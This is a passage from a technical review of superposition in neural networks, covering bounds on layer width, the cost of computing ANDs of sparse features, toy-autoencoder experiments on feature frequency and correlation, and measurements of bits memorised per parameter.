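For a million features and $\mu = 0.1$, this is about 5,500 dimensions. A trillion features would need only about 11,000, because squaring $n$ doubles its logarithm. So for a fixed tolerance and number of active features, a width of order $\log n$ is enough.

The strict minimum width of a layer depends on the precision of its numbers. With unlimited precision, one number could hold any combination of on-or-off features. Feature $i$ would add $2^i$ to it, and the binary digits of the total would show which features are on. With limited precision, the layer needs enough numbers to hold the bits that specify which features are active. Specifying 20 active features out of a million takes about 338 bits, so a layer whose numbers carry 8 bits each needs at least 43 numbers. In general, specifying $k$ active features out of $n$ takes roughly $k \log_2(n/k)$ bits.

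### Reading every combination

The width needed for reading depends on the decoder and on the inputs it must handle:

| Decoder | Active features | Order of the width | Value for $k = 20$, $n = 10^6$, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | $k \log(n/k)$ | 216 |
| Linear map, then ReLU | Nearly every random combination | $k \log n$ | 276 |
| Linear map, with or without ReLU | Every combination | $k^2 \log n$ | 5,526 |

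The last row comes from Garg and colleagues. They require a readout vector $r_i$ for each feature such that $r_i \cdot h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$ on every input with at most $k$ nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, they prove that a width of order $k^2 \log n$ is sufficient and one of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary.

The larger width is enough if each readout vector equals its feature's direction. In the worst case, all the active features push a reading the same way, so each overlap must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Putting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ into the storage formula gives $m = 4k^2 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$. Guaranteeing errors below one half with 20 active features out of a million then takes about 88,000 dimensions.

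The lower bound is harder to prove, because $r_i$ need not point along $w_i$. Garg and colleagues consider the $n \times n$ matrix of dot products $r_i \cdot w_j$, which has rank at most $m$ and diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that the other entries can't all be small unless the rank is high. So if $m$ is too small, every group of about $n/4k$ features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. There must then be many interfering pairs, and a theorem about graphs implies that some readout is disturbed by at least $2k$ features, each by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of them disturb it in the same direction, and switching on those $k$ produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

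The capacity formula $C_i$ can also greatly understate how many features a layer stores when readouts are chosen separately from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular directions and add the same vector to all of them. Readouts that are nearly perpendicular to the shared vector still recover every feature, and the width needed stays of the same order. If the shared vector is three times as long as the original directions, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and the capacities of all $n$ features sum to only about 1.2, however wide the layer is. The leverage scores, which allow for the best linear readout, still sum to the full width when $W$ has rank $m$. Arrangements like this need long vectors, because the directions must be nearly perpendicular if all the directions and readouts have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small.

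Sparse optimisation avoids the factor of $k^2$. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size $\sum_i |x_i|$ among all those that would produce the observed activation. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that with suitable directions this search recovers every input with $k$ active features exactly. The result that Garg and colleagues cite assumes an activation without noise. A network layer computes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each, so it can't do this search in one step.

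Adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear readout doesn't improve the worst case. For on-or-off features, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a linear readout followed by any increasing function. Such a function preserves order, so if its output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, the linear readout already separated them. In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, a ReLU decoder did much better than any linear one on average, but it failed when both features were on. The worst-case bound requires the readout to work for every combination of features.

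### Reading typical combinations

Most combinations of active features are much easier to read than the worst one. If the active features are chosen at random, their contributions to a reading have mixed signs and largely cancel, so the total grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. A single overlap is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which makes the total about $\sqrt{k/m}$. The width then has to grow only in proportion to $k$, apart from the logarithmic factor.

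*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the toy autoencoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ with on-or-off features. A reading counts as correct if the output is positive for exactly the active features. When the directions form a nearly tight frame with small overlaps, random sets of $k$ active features are read correctly with high probability for $k$ up to order $m/\log n$. If every set must be read correctly, random Gaussian directions allow $k$ only up to about $\sqrt{m/\log n}$.

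An equiangular tight frame does slightly better. This is a set of unit vectors whose overlaps all have the same size, the smallest possible for that many vectors. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, that size is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and every set of $k$ active features can be read correctly for $k$ up to order $\sqrt{m}$. But the frame has at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors, so it can't represent exponentially many features.

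A ReLU removes negative interference, so negative overlaps are preferable to positive ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the overlaps cannot all be negative in an equiangular tight frame with more than $m + 1$ directions. At most one direction in such a frame has overlaps mostly of one sign.

### The price of choosing what to compute

Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with $m$ neurons has only $m$ linear readouts, far fewer than the $n$ features it could read. They take this as a sign that layers do more than extract single features.

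In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit quantify the width and parameters needed to compute new features. Their main example has $n$ on-or-off inputs and a list of $F$ pairs of inputs. For each pair, in list order, the network must output the logical AND, which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The architecture is the same for every list, and only the parameters change.

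Two different lists require different outputs on some input, so they can't use the same parameter setting. With $B$ bits of parameters there are $2^B$ settings, so $B$ must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists. For example, four inputs form six pairs, which gives $6 \times 5 = 30$ ordered lists of two different pairs. Five bits are enough to tell 30 lists apart, and four are not. In general, any $F$ pairs have $F!$ possible orders, so

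$$B \ge \log_2 F! \approx F \log_2 F - 1.44\,F$$

The network therefore needs at least on the order of $F \log F$ bits of parameters. The argument makes no assumptions about how the network computes, so it holds for every activation function and connection pattern.

To express this in terms of width, suppose each layer maps $m$ numbers to $m$ numbers, which takes $m^2$ weights. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, the network has on the order of $m^2$ bits, and the number of computed features $F$ can be at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$. For $m = 4{,}096$, $m^2$ is about 16.8 million and $\log_2 m$ is 12, so the limit is about 1.4 million features, ignoring constant factors.

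The constants matter. One such layer with 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits, so the inequality above allows about 12 million ANDs. The same width can store far more features. By the formula for random directions, 4,096 dimensions have room for about $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions if overlaps up to 0.2 are acceptable.

The theorem sets a lower bound on the parameter bits that one architecture needs to handle every list in the family. It doesn't set a bound for any single function, because one could build a single list into the architecture, and the counting argument would then require no parameter bits.

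The bits are needed more to specify the connections than the logic. Adler and Shavit derive a bound of the same form for a network that only puts its $n$ features into a specified order. Such a network computes nothing new, but it needs on the order of $n \log n$ bits to specify which of the $n!$ orders it produces.

Much of the bound also comes from requiring the outputs in a particular order. If only the set of ANDs matters, and it contains at most half of all pairs, the bound falls to order $F \log \frac{n(n-1)}{2F}$. At exactly half of the pairs, this is one bit per AND, before constants. Only one set contains every pair, so in that case counting gives no bound. Order matters when the later layers are fixed and each result must arrive in a particular place. If training adjusts those layers too, part of the order does not need to be fixed in advance. Adler and Shavit accept that their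 sharpest bounds may overstate the limits when order is irrelevant.

Adler and Shavit show that a bound of order $F \log F$ still holds when the network may be wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Two lists whose correct outputs differ on more than $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs still can't share a parameter setting, because that setting would be wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the inputs for at least one of them.

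### A network close to the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of $F$ ANDs, when few inputs are active, with a width of order $\sqrt{F}\log F$. The lower bound on width is of order $\sqrt{F \log F}$, so there isn't much room for improvement. When no input appears in too many of the ANDs, the network works as follows:

1. It estimates each input feature by averaging over the neurons that carry it.
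2. Each AND has its own small random set of neurons, and the network adds both inputs of the AND to every neuron in the set.
3. It subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which leaves a 1 in those neurons if both inputs are on and, apart from interference, a 0 otherwise.
4. It averages over each set, writes the results into a fresh random code for the next layer, and uses thresholds to remove what leaked in from overlapping sets.

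Step 1 produces one number per feature, which would normally take a layer much wider than $m$. But consecutive linear steps multiply out into a single $m \times m$ matrix, and the finished network contains only these products. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need a different arrangement, because the sets would interfere too much. A more serious restriction is that with $k$ active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order $k\,2^k \log n$, so the construction is practical only for very small $k$.

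### All pairs at once

Hänni and colleagues study a network that must compute the ANDs of all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of $n$ on-or-off features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$ is the AND of the two features. Their construction instead shares each neuron among many pairs. Each neuron receives each feature with probability $p$, adds up the features it receives, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if at least two of those features are on. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of the neurons that receive both.

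Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and $p$ is 0.05, so that a typical pair of features shares 25 neurons. If both features are on and no others are, all 25 neurons have the value 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is on, together with one unrelated feature, the average should be 0. But each of the 25 neurons has a 5% chance of also receiving the unrelated feature, which would give it the value 1, so the average is about 0.05. If neither is on but two unrelated features are, the average is about 0.0025.

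The total number of features, $n$, has little effect on the width needed. It adds only logarithmic factors, which arise because the averages must be right for every pair at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the width needs to grow only like a power of $\log n$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted reading error.

This is far below the width that Adler and Shavit require, but the two results don't conflict. Adler and Shavit's bound on parameters holds for any network, but deriving a bound on width from it assumes $m \times m$ matrices. In the shared-neuron construction, each input feature has its own input to the network and each AND has its own readout. The $F$ readouts have $m$ numbers each, which leaves ample room for $F \log F$ bits even when $m$ is small. The random connections also carry no information about which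 ANDs are wanted. The network must encode that information once it has to write selected ANDs back into an $m$-dimensional vector.

When the input features already share dimensions, Hänni and colleagues give larger widths. Their theorem for a single layer gives a width of about $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, although their abstract gives $n^{2/3}$. They also need $n^{2/3}$ for deep networks, where small errors would otherwise grow from layer to layer. To remove these errors, they insert layers that write each feature to a random set of neurons and round every neuron to the nearest whole number. A network of width $m$ can then imitate a logical circuit with about $m^{1.5}$ features per layer, or 262,000 for $m = 4{,}096$, ignoring constants. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this with the nearly quadratic number of features that Adler and Shavit reach by thresholding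 after each stage.

Hänni and colleagues require every linear reading of a stored feature to be within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. A threshold that separates "on" readings from "off" readings is not enough, because if the gap between them can be arbitrarily small, there are cases where no single layer of any width makes the AND of two such features separable.

They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. Finding that a linear probe can read an AND is therefore little evidence that the network uses it. In this sense, making a feature readable can take almost no resources, and the resources go to selecting it for later use. The proof doesn't show whether training finds such arrangements, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with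 50 neurons that appears to compute 100 functions in superposition.

### Errors that gates share

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also work out the constants for a closely related task. A vector $h$ of width $m$ stores $n$ on-or-off features along random directions, and $k$ of them, chosen at random, are active. Each pair of features has an AND gate that adds the readings $w_i \cdot h$ and $w_j \cdot h$ and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5. Each gate has its own readout unit, so a million features need about 500 billion units. The results therefore concern the width of the stored vector, and a network that computed all these ANDs would be vastly larger.

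Gates that use the same feature share its reading. If an inactive feature has a high reading, many gates that pair it with an active feature can cross the threshold. Errors therefore come in bunches, and their expected number can be large even if most inputs produce none. This means that requiring the expected number of errors to vanish is different from requiring all the outputs to be right with probability close to 1.

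Write $\lambda_1 = \sqrt{2 \ln k}$ and $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{2 \ln (n-k)}$. These are approximately the largest reading errors among the active and the inactive features, in units of the typical error $\sqrt{k/m}$. For $k = 20$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ they are about 2.45 and 5.26, and the required widths are:

| Criterion | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors vanishes | $8k(\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_0^2) \approx 5{,}380$ | $2k\left(\sqrt{2}\,\lambda_1 + \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_0^2}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}430$ |
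| All outputs are right with probability near 1 | $4k(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2 \approx 4{,}750$ | $k(3\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2 \approx 3{,}175$ |

At a threshold of 1.5, the gates most at risk have one active input. Their sum should be 1, so an error of 0.5 is enough to make them fail. The largest error among them combines the largest error among the active features with the largest among the inactive ones, so setting $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)\sqrt{k/m}$ equal to 0.5 gives the width at which all outputs are right. The expected number of wrong outputs depends on each gate separately, as if all 20 million gates with one active input had independent errors. The largest of that many independent errors would be $\sqrt{2(\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_0^2)}\sqrt{k/m}$, which is larger than $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)\sqrt{k/m}$. The two criteria agree for gates that have no features in common.

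The best threshold is higher than 1.5 because only 190 gates have both inputs active. There are many more chances of a false positive than of a false negative, so the gates with one active input need the larger margin. The best threshold for getting all the outputs right is about 1.61.

These first-order formulas become accurate as $k$ and $n$ grow, and they locate the transition from failure to success. In simulations with 1,024 active features and a nearly optimal threshold, Li and colleagues found that all outputs were right in about 15% of trials at the predicted width and in 97% at 1.35 times that width. In an extreme case with an extremely large $n$, all 4,096 trials were free of errors even though the expected number of errors was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$, because very rare inputs with enormous numbers of errors account for the whole average.

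Reading the individual features with a threshold takes a width of $k(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$, or about 1,190 in the same example. Computing the ANDs directly from the stored vector takes 2.7 times that width, because each gate adds two noisy readings. Recovering every feature first and then computing exact ANDs would avoid the extra width, but it would require a separate unit for each of the million features. If the ANDs have to be right for every active set, the width goes back up to order $k^2 \log n$ when $k$ is small compared with $n$.

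Part of the width is needed because the features are stored as a sum of directions. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that stores $k$ active features in only $2k$ numbers, whatever the total number of features $n$. The numbers are the coefficients of the polynomial $\prod_l (y - l)^2$, where $l$ runs over the indices of the active features. A weighted sum of the coefficients gives the polynomial's value at $y = i$, which is 0 if feature $i$ is active and at least 1 if it isn't. The values for two features therefore add up to 0 only if both are active. For 20 active features out of a million, the code has 40 numbers, but the largest can have about 240 digits.

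### Which costs add up

Features mostly share the width needed to store and read them, so that width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. By the formula $k(3\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$, with 20 features active, going from one million features to two million raises the width from about 3,175 to 3,241, an increase of 66 dimensions, even though the number of feature pairs quadruples. With one million features, going from 20 active to 40 raises the width from about 3,175 to about 7,190.

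The width a feature needs therefore depends on how often it is active. Near $k = 20$, the formula gives about 190 more dimensions for each additional active feature, so a feature active on one input in a million would add about 0.0002 dimensions. A feature active on more than about 0.5% of inputs would add more than one dimension, so giving it its own dimension would take less width. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that all features are equally frequent.

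Parameters come closer to adding up feature by feature. In Adler and Shavit's family, specifying each new AND takes as many bits as picking one of the remaining pairs. A million inputs give about 500 billion pairs, so each AND adds about 39 bits, and the total is very nearly $39F$ bits. This assumes that every list of ANDs is equally likely. If the useful ANDs follow a pattern, describing the pattern can take far fewer bits than listing them.

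The same may hold for whole circuits. *Circuits in superposition*, from Apollo Research, argues that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total parameter counts, not their neuron counts. The researchers later corrected some of the mathematics but kept the main conclusion.

Reading errors are harder to assign to single features, because when a high reading of one inactive feature makes many gates fail together, the damage depends on which gates use that feature and which other features are active. A computed feature also takes up room in the next layer whenever it is active. If a layer passed on the AND of every pair of 20 active features, the next layer would have to store 190 active features at once.

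## Experiments on how often features occur

The estimate that a feature active on one input in a million adds about 0.0002 dimensions also assumes that the network stores every feature, which a trained network may not do. To find out which features a trained network stores and how much room each one gets, researchers train small networks on features they have chosen, with known frequencies.

### Phase diagrams for two and three features

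Elhage and colleagues started with two features and a single dimension in their toy autoencoder. They set the first feature's importance to 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability $p$ that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has three regions, in which the network ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores the two features in opposite directions.

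A short calculation shows roughly where the boundaries lie. Suppose both directions have length 1 and active values are uniform between 0 and 1. When both features are active, sharing the dimension makes each output wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. If the second feature has importance $I$, the expected losses are

$$\text{sharing: } \frac{p^2 (1 + I)}{6}, \qquad \text{dropping the second feature: } I \left( \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4} \right)$$

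Sharing gives the lower loss when $p$ is below $4I/(2 + 5I)$. If the two features are equally important, each must be active on fewer than 57% of inputs. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16%. Elhage and colleagues compared formulas of this kind and found that the loss curves cross at an angle, so the best arrangement changes abruptly at the boundary. Diagrams for three features in two dimensions also have sharp boundaries.

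In these diagrams all the features are equally frequent. If two equally important features have frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, sharing adds $p_1 p_2 / 3$ to the loss, and dropping the second adds $p_2/3 - p_2^2/4$. When $p_2$ is small, both amounts are nearly proportional to it, so the choice depends mainly on the first feature's frequency.

Pairs are a special case, though, because the ReLU removes all the negative interference between the two features. When more features share the space, some overlaps are positive, so an active feature adds to the output for a rare one even when the rare one is absent, as it nearly always is. Making a feature rarer reduces the benefit of storing it without reducing this interference.

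This may be why rarer features get less space in another of the experiments. Elhage and colleagues started from the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the rare feature's vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

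### Ten thousand identical features

Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a much larger scale. Their main experiment used 10,000 independent features, all equally important and equally frequent, with $k = 50$ active on average. Active values were uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. They varied the width $m$ and measured the length of every feature's vector after training.

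In wide networks all the vectors have nearly the same length, but in narrow ones they split into two groups, one with lengths around 1 and the other with lengths close to zero, so the network stores some features and drops the rest. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation, and they define the critical width as the smallest width at which the lengths no longer form two groups. As the width grows, the stored group grows continuously until it includes every feature.

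The features are statistically identical, so which ones the network drops must depend on the random starting vectors and the random training data. The space a feature takes up therefore depends on more than the feature's own properties. In the same network, one feature can take up part of a dimension while another with the same frequency, importance and distribution of values takes up almost nothing.

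Networks that stored only some of the features still used superposition, because at every width they stored more features than they had dimensions. The ratio of stored features to dimensions peaked near the critical width. With $k = 50$, networks with a width of 350 or more stored all 10,000 features, which is about 29 features per dimension at a width of 350.

To explain the critical width, Guo and colleagues compare the error from dropping a feature with the error from storing it. Dropping one adds an error of about $\frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{k}{n}$, or 0.0067, at any width. If the network stores $r$ of the $n$ features, each stored feature has an error of about

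$$\frac{2 k^2 r}{3 n^2 m} \ln \frac{n}{k}$$

This comes from interference, which the theory treats as normally distributed noise. When the network stores all 10,000 features, the error per feature is about $0.88/m$, where $m$ is the network's width. At a width of about 132, this equals the error from dropping a feature.

But the critical width is twice that. One more stored feature also adds interference to all the others, and the formula shows how much. The error per stored feature is proportional to $r$, so the total is proportional to $r^2$, and adding a feature raises the total by twice that feature's own error. Half of the increase falls on other features. Storing the last feature is worthwhile only when both halves together are less than 0.0067, which gives a critical width of

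$$m^* \approx k \ln \frac{n}{k}$$

For $k = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$ this is about 265. Below the critical width, the network stores features until one more would add as much error as it removes. According to the formula, a network of half the critical width stores half the features.

Guo and colleagues trained networks with a decoder that applies only a linear map and a ReLU. Below a width of order $k \ln(n/k)$, the trained networks no longer stored every feature. Sparse optimisation needs a width of the same order. When they varied $k$ and divided each width by $k \ln(n/k)$, the transition came at about the same value each time.

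The constant in front is less reliable. It depends on how much the active values vary, and equals 1 when they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The formula predicts that the critical width rises as active values vary more, but in the trained networks it fell. Solving the theory numerically, without the approximations for large $n$ and $k$, gives the right trend.

The loss also scales differently on the two sides of the transition. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to $k$ and depends only weakly on the width. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, and it grows roughly as $k^2$ and falls as $1/m$. Trained networks do slightly better than the theory here. Their overlaps already have the smallest possible variance, but training also skews the interference towards negative values, which the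 ReLU removes.

### Frequent features get more room and shorter vectors

Guo and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal. They ranked the features and set the frequency of feature $i$ in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ all frequencies are equal, and larger values make them more unequal. As the width increases, the network stores the most frequent features first and the rarest last. The critical width is therefore larger than for equal frequencies, although the loss is lower.

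The researchers measured how much room each feature gets with a version of the leverage score that ignores vector length. More frequent features had shorter vectors and higher scores, and the higher scores meant they had less interference.

Frequent features may have shorter vectors because of how the decoder handles noise. A rare feature is almost always absent, so most of the error it can have comes from interference that passes through the ReLU. A strongly negative offset blocks this interference, but it also lowers the reading when the feature is present. A longer vector makes up for this because the reading grows with the squared length. A frequent feature has less interference to block, so its offset can be closer to zero and its vector shorter.

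Vector length is therefore a poor measure of a feature's cost. Among the stored features, the most frequent have the most room and the shortest vectors. The dropped features are the rarest and have vectors close to zero, so length doesn't consistently rise or fall with frequency.

The theory behind these trends assumes that every frequency is close to the average. Even the mild setting $\alpha = 0.2$ breaks this assumption, since the most frequent of 10,000 features is then about five times as frequent as the average one. The theory still predicted the direction of each effect in the trained networks, but it overestimated the size. The division between stored and dropped features stayed clear up to an $\alpha$ of about 1, but at $\alpha = 2$ the lengths varied continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest. Word frequencies in natural language have an exponent of about 1, at the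 upper edge of the range where the division was clear.

In an earlier experiment, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*) found the opposite relation between frequency and length. They also trained the toy autoencoder on features with unequal frequencies, but their more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they included an extra training term that pulled every vector towards length 1. Some of their frequency distributions were also much more skewed. Either difference could explain the reversal. Either way, one can't infer how much room a feature has from its length without knowing how the network was trained.

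### How the loss falls with width

Liu and colleagues used the extra term to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, the network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions. With the sign reversed, so that the term pulled the features' lengths towards 1, the network stored nearly all the features. They used 1,000 features, with one active on average, and network widths from 10 to 100.

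When superposition is weak, the loss is about 4/3 of the summed frequencies of the ignored features. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the summed frequency of the features after the first $m$ falls as $m^{-(\alpha - 1)}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only about 13%.

When superposition is strong and feature frequencies are fairly even, doubling the width $m$ halves the loss. The loss comes from squared overlaps between feature directions. Training makes these overlaps more uniform than those between random directions, but their average is still about $1/m$, so the loss falls as $1/m$ for many different frequency distributions.

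With very skewed frequencies, the exponent depends on $\alpha$ again and is close to $2(\alpha - 1)$. To explain this, Liu and colleagues start from the fact that about $m^2/2$ directions can have nearly equal, small overlaps. They conjecture that the most frequent features occupy these directions and contribute almost no loss. The remaining loss would then come from all the features after the first $m^2/2$, whose summed frequency falls as $m^{-2(\alpha - 1)}$. They acknowledge that the real arrangement is more complicated.

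They then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. As features they took the tokens, the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary. The feature directions were the rows of the final matrix, which turns an activation into a score for each token. The average squared overlap of these rows fell roughly as $1/m$. To the models' losses they fitted

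$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ depends on the text and the model family but not on the width. The fitted exponent $a$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. By converting a published scaling law for the Chinchilla models from parameter count to width, they got $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

Both exponents are near the 1 that the toy model predicts, but the fit doesn't isolate the error that comes from storing features. It uses the total error in predicting the next token, and larger models in a family have more layers as well as wider ones. Liu and colleagues note that part of the total error should come from the processing in those layers. If that part fell at a similar rate as models grew, the fit would give a similar exponent. The measured overlaps are more direct evidence of superposition, but only for tokens, and a model may represent many other features.

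### How quickly a network learns rare features

Frequency also affects how long a feature takes to learn, and this effect depends on superposition. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to multiply each of 1,024 features by its own coefficient. When each feature had its own dimension, the network learned each coefficient separately, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency, so a feature that occurred a tenth as often took ten times as long to learn.

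Chen and colleagues then forced the features through fewer dimensions, along fixed random directions, and added a ReLU. Each weight then affected many features at once. The errors on frequent and rare features fell together, and in the middle of training the total loss fell roughly as one over the training time, whatever the frequencies were. Without superposition, the loss falls only as time to the power $-0.09$ when $\alpha = 1.1$ and the coefficients are equal. Chen and colleagues measured the faster decline but could not derive its exponent. The width still limits how low the loss eventually gets.

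### Features that occur together

All these experiments used independent features, in which interference carries no information about the feature it disturbs. If two features tend to occur together, it does. Suppose they have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, and share one dimension with the same direction, so that $h = x_1 + x_2$. The best linear decoder then explains a fraction

$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

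of each feature's variance. With no correlation this is the familiar one half. With a correlation of 0.6 it is 80%, and two features that always have the same value fit into one dimension without any error.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks tended to represent correlated features in one of three ways, depending on how much room they had. With enough room, the network gave the features in a correlated group perpendicular directions. With less room, it placed them close together, so that interference between them was positive. With even less, it merged them and stored only their sum. Features that never occur together tended to interfere negatively.

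Prieto and colleagues studied correlations in real text using their autoencoder, which encodes 10,000 words from an encyclopedia. They trained it on about 1.6 million samples, each covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

Interference can account for a large part of a correct reading. In the ideal case, where the correlations are strong enough for the data to fit into $m$ dimensions exactly, a linear autoencoder makes no error. If we measure each feature from its average, the reading of feature $i$ has two parts:

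$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\, x_i = x_i$$

Part of a feature's reading comes from its own vector, and the rest is interference from all the other features. A feature whose vector has a squared length of 0.2 would thus get 80% of its reading from the features it occurs with.

The word "Christmas" comes close to this in the trained network. When it is the only word in the input, its output is 0.2 instead of 1. In ordinary text, words such as "December" and "Day" add much of the missing 0.8, and in 81% of validation samples that contain "Christmas", the network reconstructs it better than when it appears alone. If those words appear without "Christmas", a negative offset and the ReLU keep the output for "Christmas" low. The offset also makes "Christmas" harder to reconstruct in an unusual context.

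How well a network represents a rare word can depend almost completely on the word's context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. The network explains more than half of their variance in ordinary text, but almost none when each word appears alone. Testing one feature at a time would therefore make it seem that the network hardly stores them.

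A network also needs smaller weights if it relies on correlations. If each of 10,000 words has a direction of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 10,000. For a linear autoencoder that projects the data onto the best 800 dimensions, the sum is 800. Weight decay penalises this sum. Prieto and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay made more use of correlations and placed related words closer together.

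For a network of width 800, they also tested how much a linear decoder could read, counting a word as readable if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words were readable with a linear decoder and another 4,073 only with a nonlinear one, so a linear probe would miss most of the words that this network stores. The other 5,405 words were in neither group, presumably because even the nonlinear decoder explained less than half of their variance.

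The arrangement of a group of features also depends on the network's width. In narrow networks the months form a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. As the width grows, the months' directions become perpendicular and the circle disappears, while the Roman numerals from one to ten still overlap in an ordered pattern. The directions of words can cluster by meaning even when the network stores those words poorly, explaining less than 30% of their variance.

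### Facts stored per parameter

The experiments described so far measure how much room the activations have for features. Other experiments measure how much information the weights can hold, by training language models to memorise facts and counting the bits stored. A fact here is an association, such as the one between a person's name and date of birth. It need not correspond to a feature, because the model can produce the date when given the name without having a direction for that pairing.

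The best-known measurement is by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determines the work city. Because the attributes are random, their bits are easy to count. There are 100 majors, so a major takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, and the 67,200 possible birth dates take 16 bits. All the attributes of one person, including a random pronoun, take about 48 bits, and the name adds a few more. Allen-Zhu and Li use a trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divide by its number of parameters.

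Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for different depths, widths and amounts of data, and even for models without the fully connected layers that usually contain most of a transformer's weights. At that rate, a person's major takes about 3 parameters and a birth date about 8, though these are averages, and neither fact need be stored in particular parameters. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

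Facts seen only 100 times took up twice as much of the model, at about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models store rare knowledge at this lower rate. But all the facts in that experiment were equally rare, and the whole model had less training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when rare and common facts have to share a model's limited capacity.

Another of their experiments did include competition, with seven of every eight training tokens coming from "junk" text and one from the useful biographies. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. With 300 exposures, they still stored just a third as much as models trained without junk stored after 100. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, although the facts, the junk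 and the number of parameters stayed the same.

Later measurements give different constants. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. They increased the amount of data until the number of memorised bits stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied their method to a task with random labels and measured a slope of 0.78.

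*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured memorization in adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. The highest measurement for an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 2.0 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, partly because training was short and partly because the method counts a sequence only if the model can encode it in fewer than the 704 bits that a random sequence contains. On the largest dataset, an adapter for a smaller model measured zero even though it had learned a good deal about the overall statistics of the sequences.

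| Source | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter | At least 2.0 |

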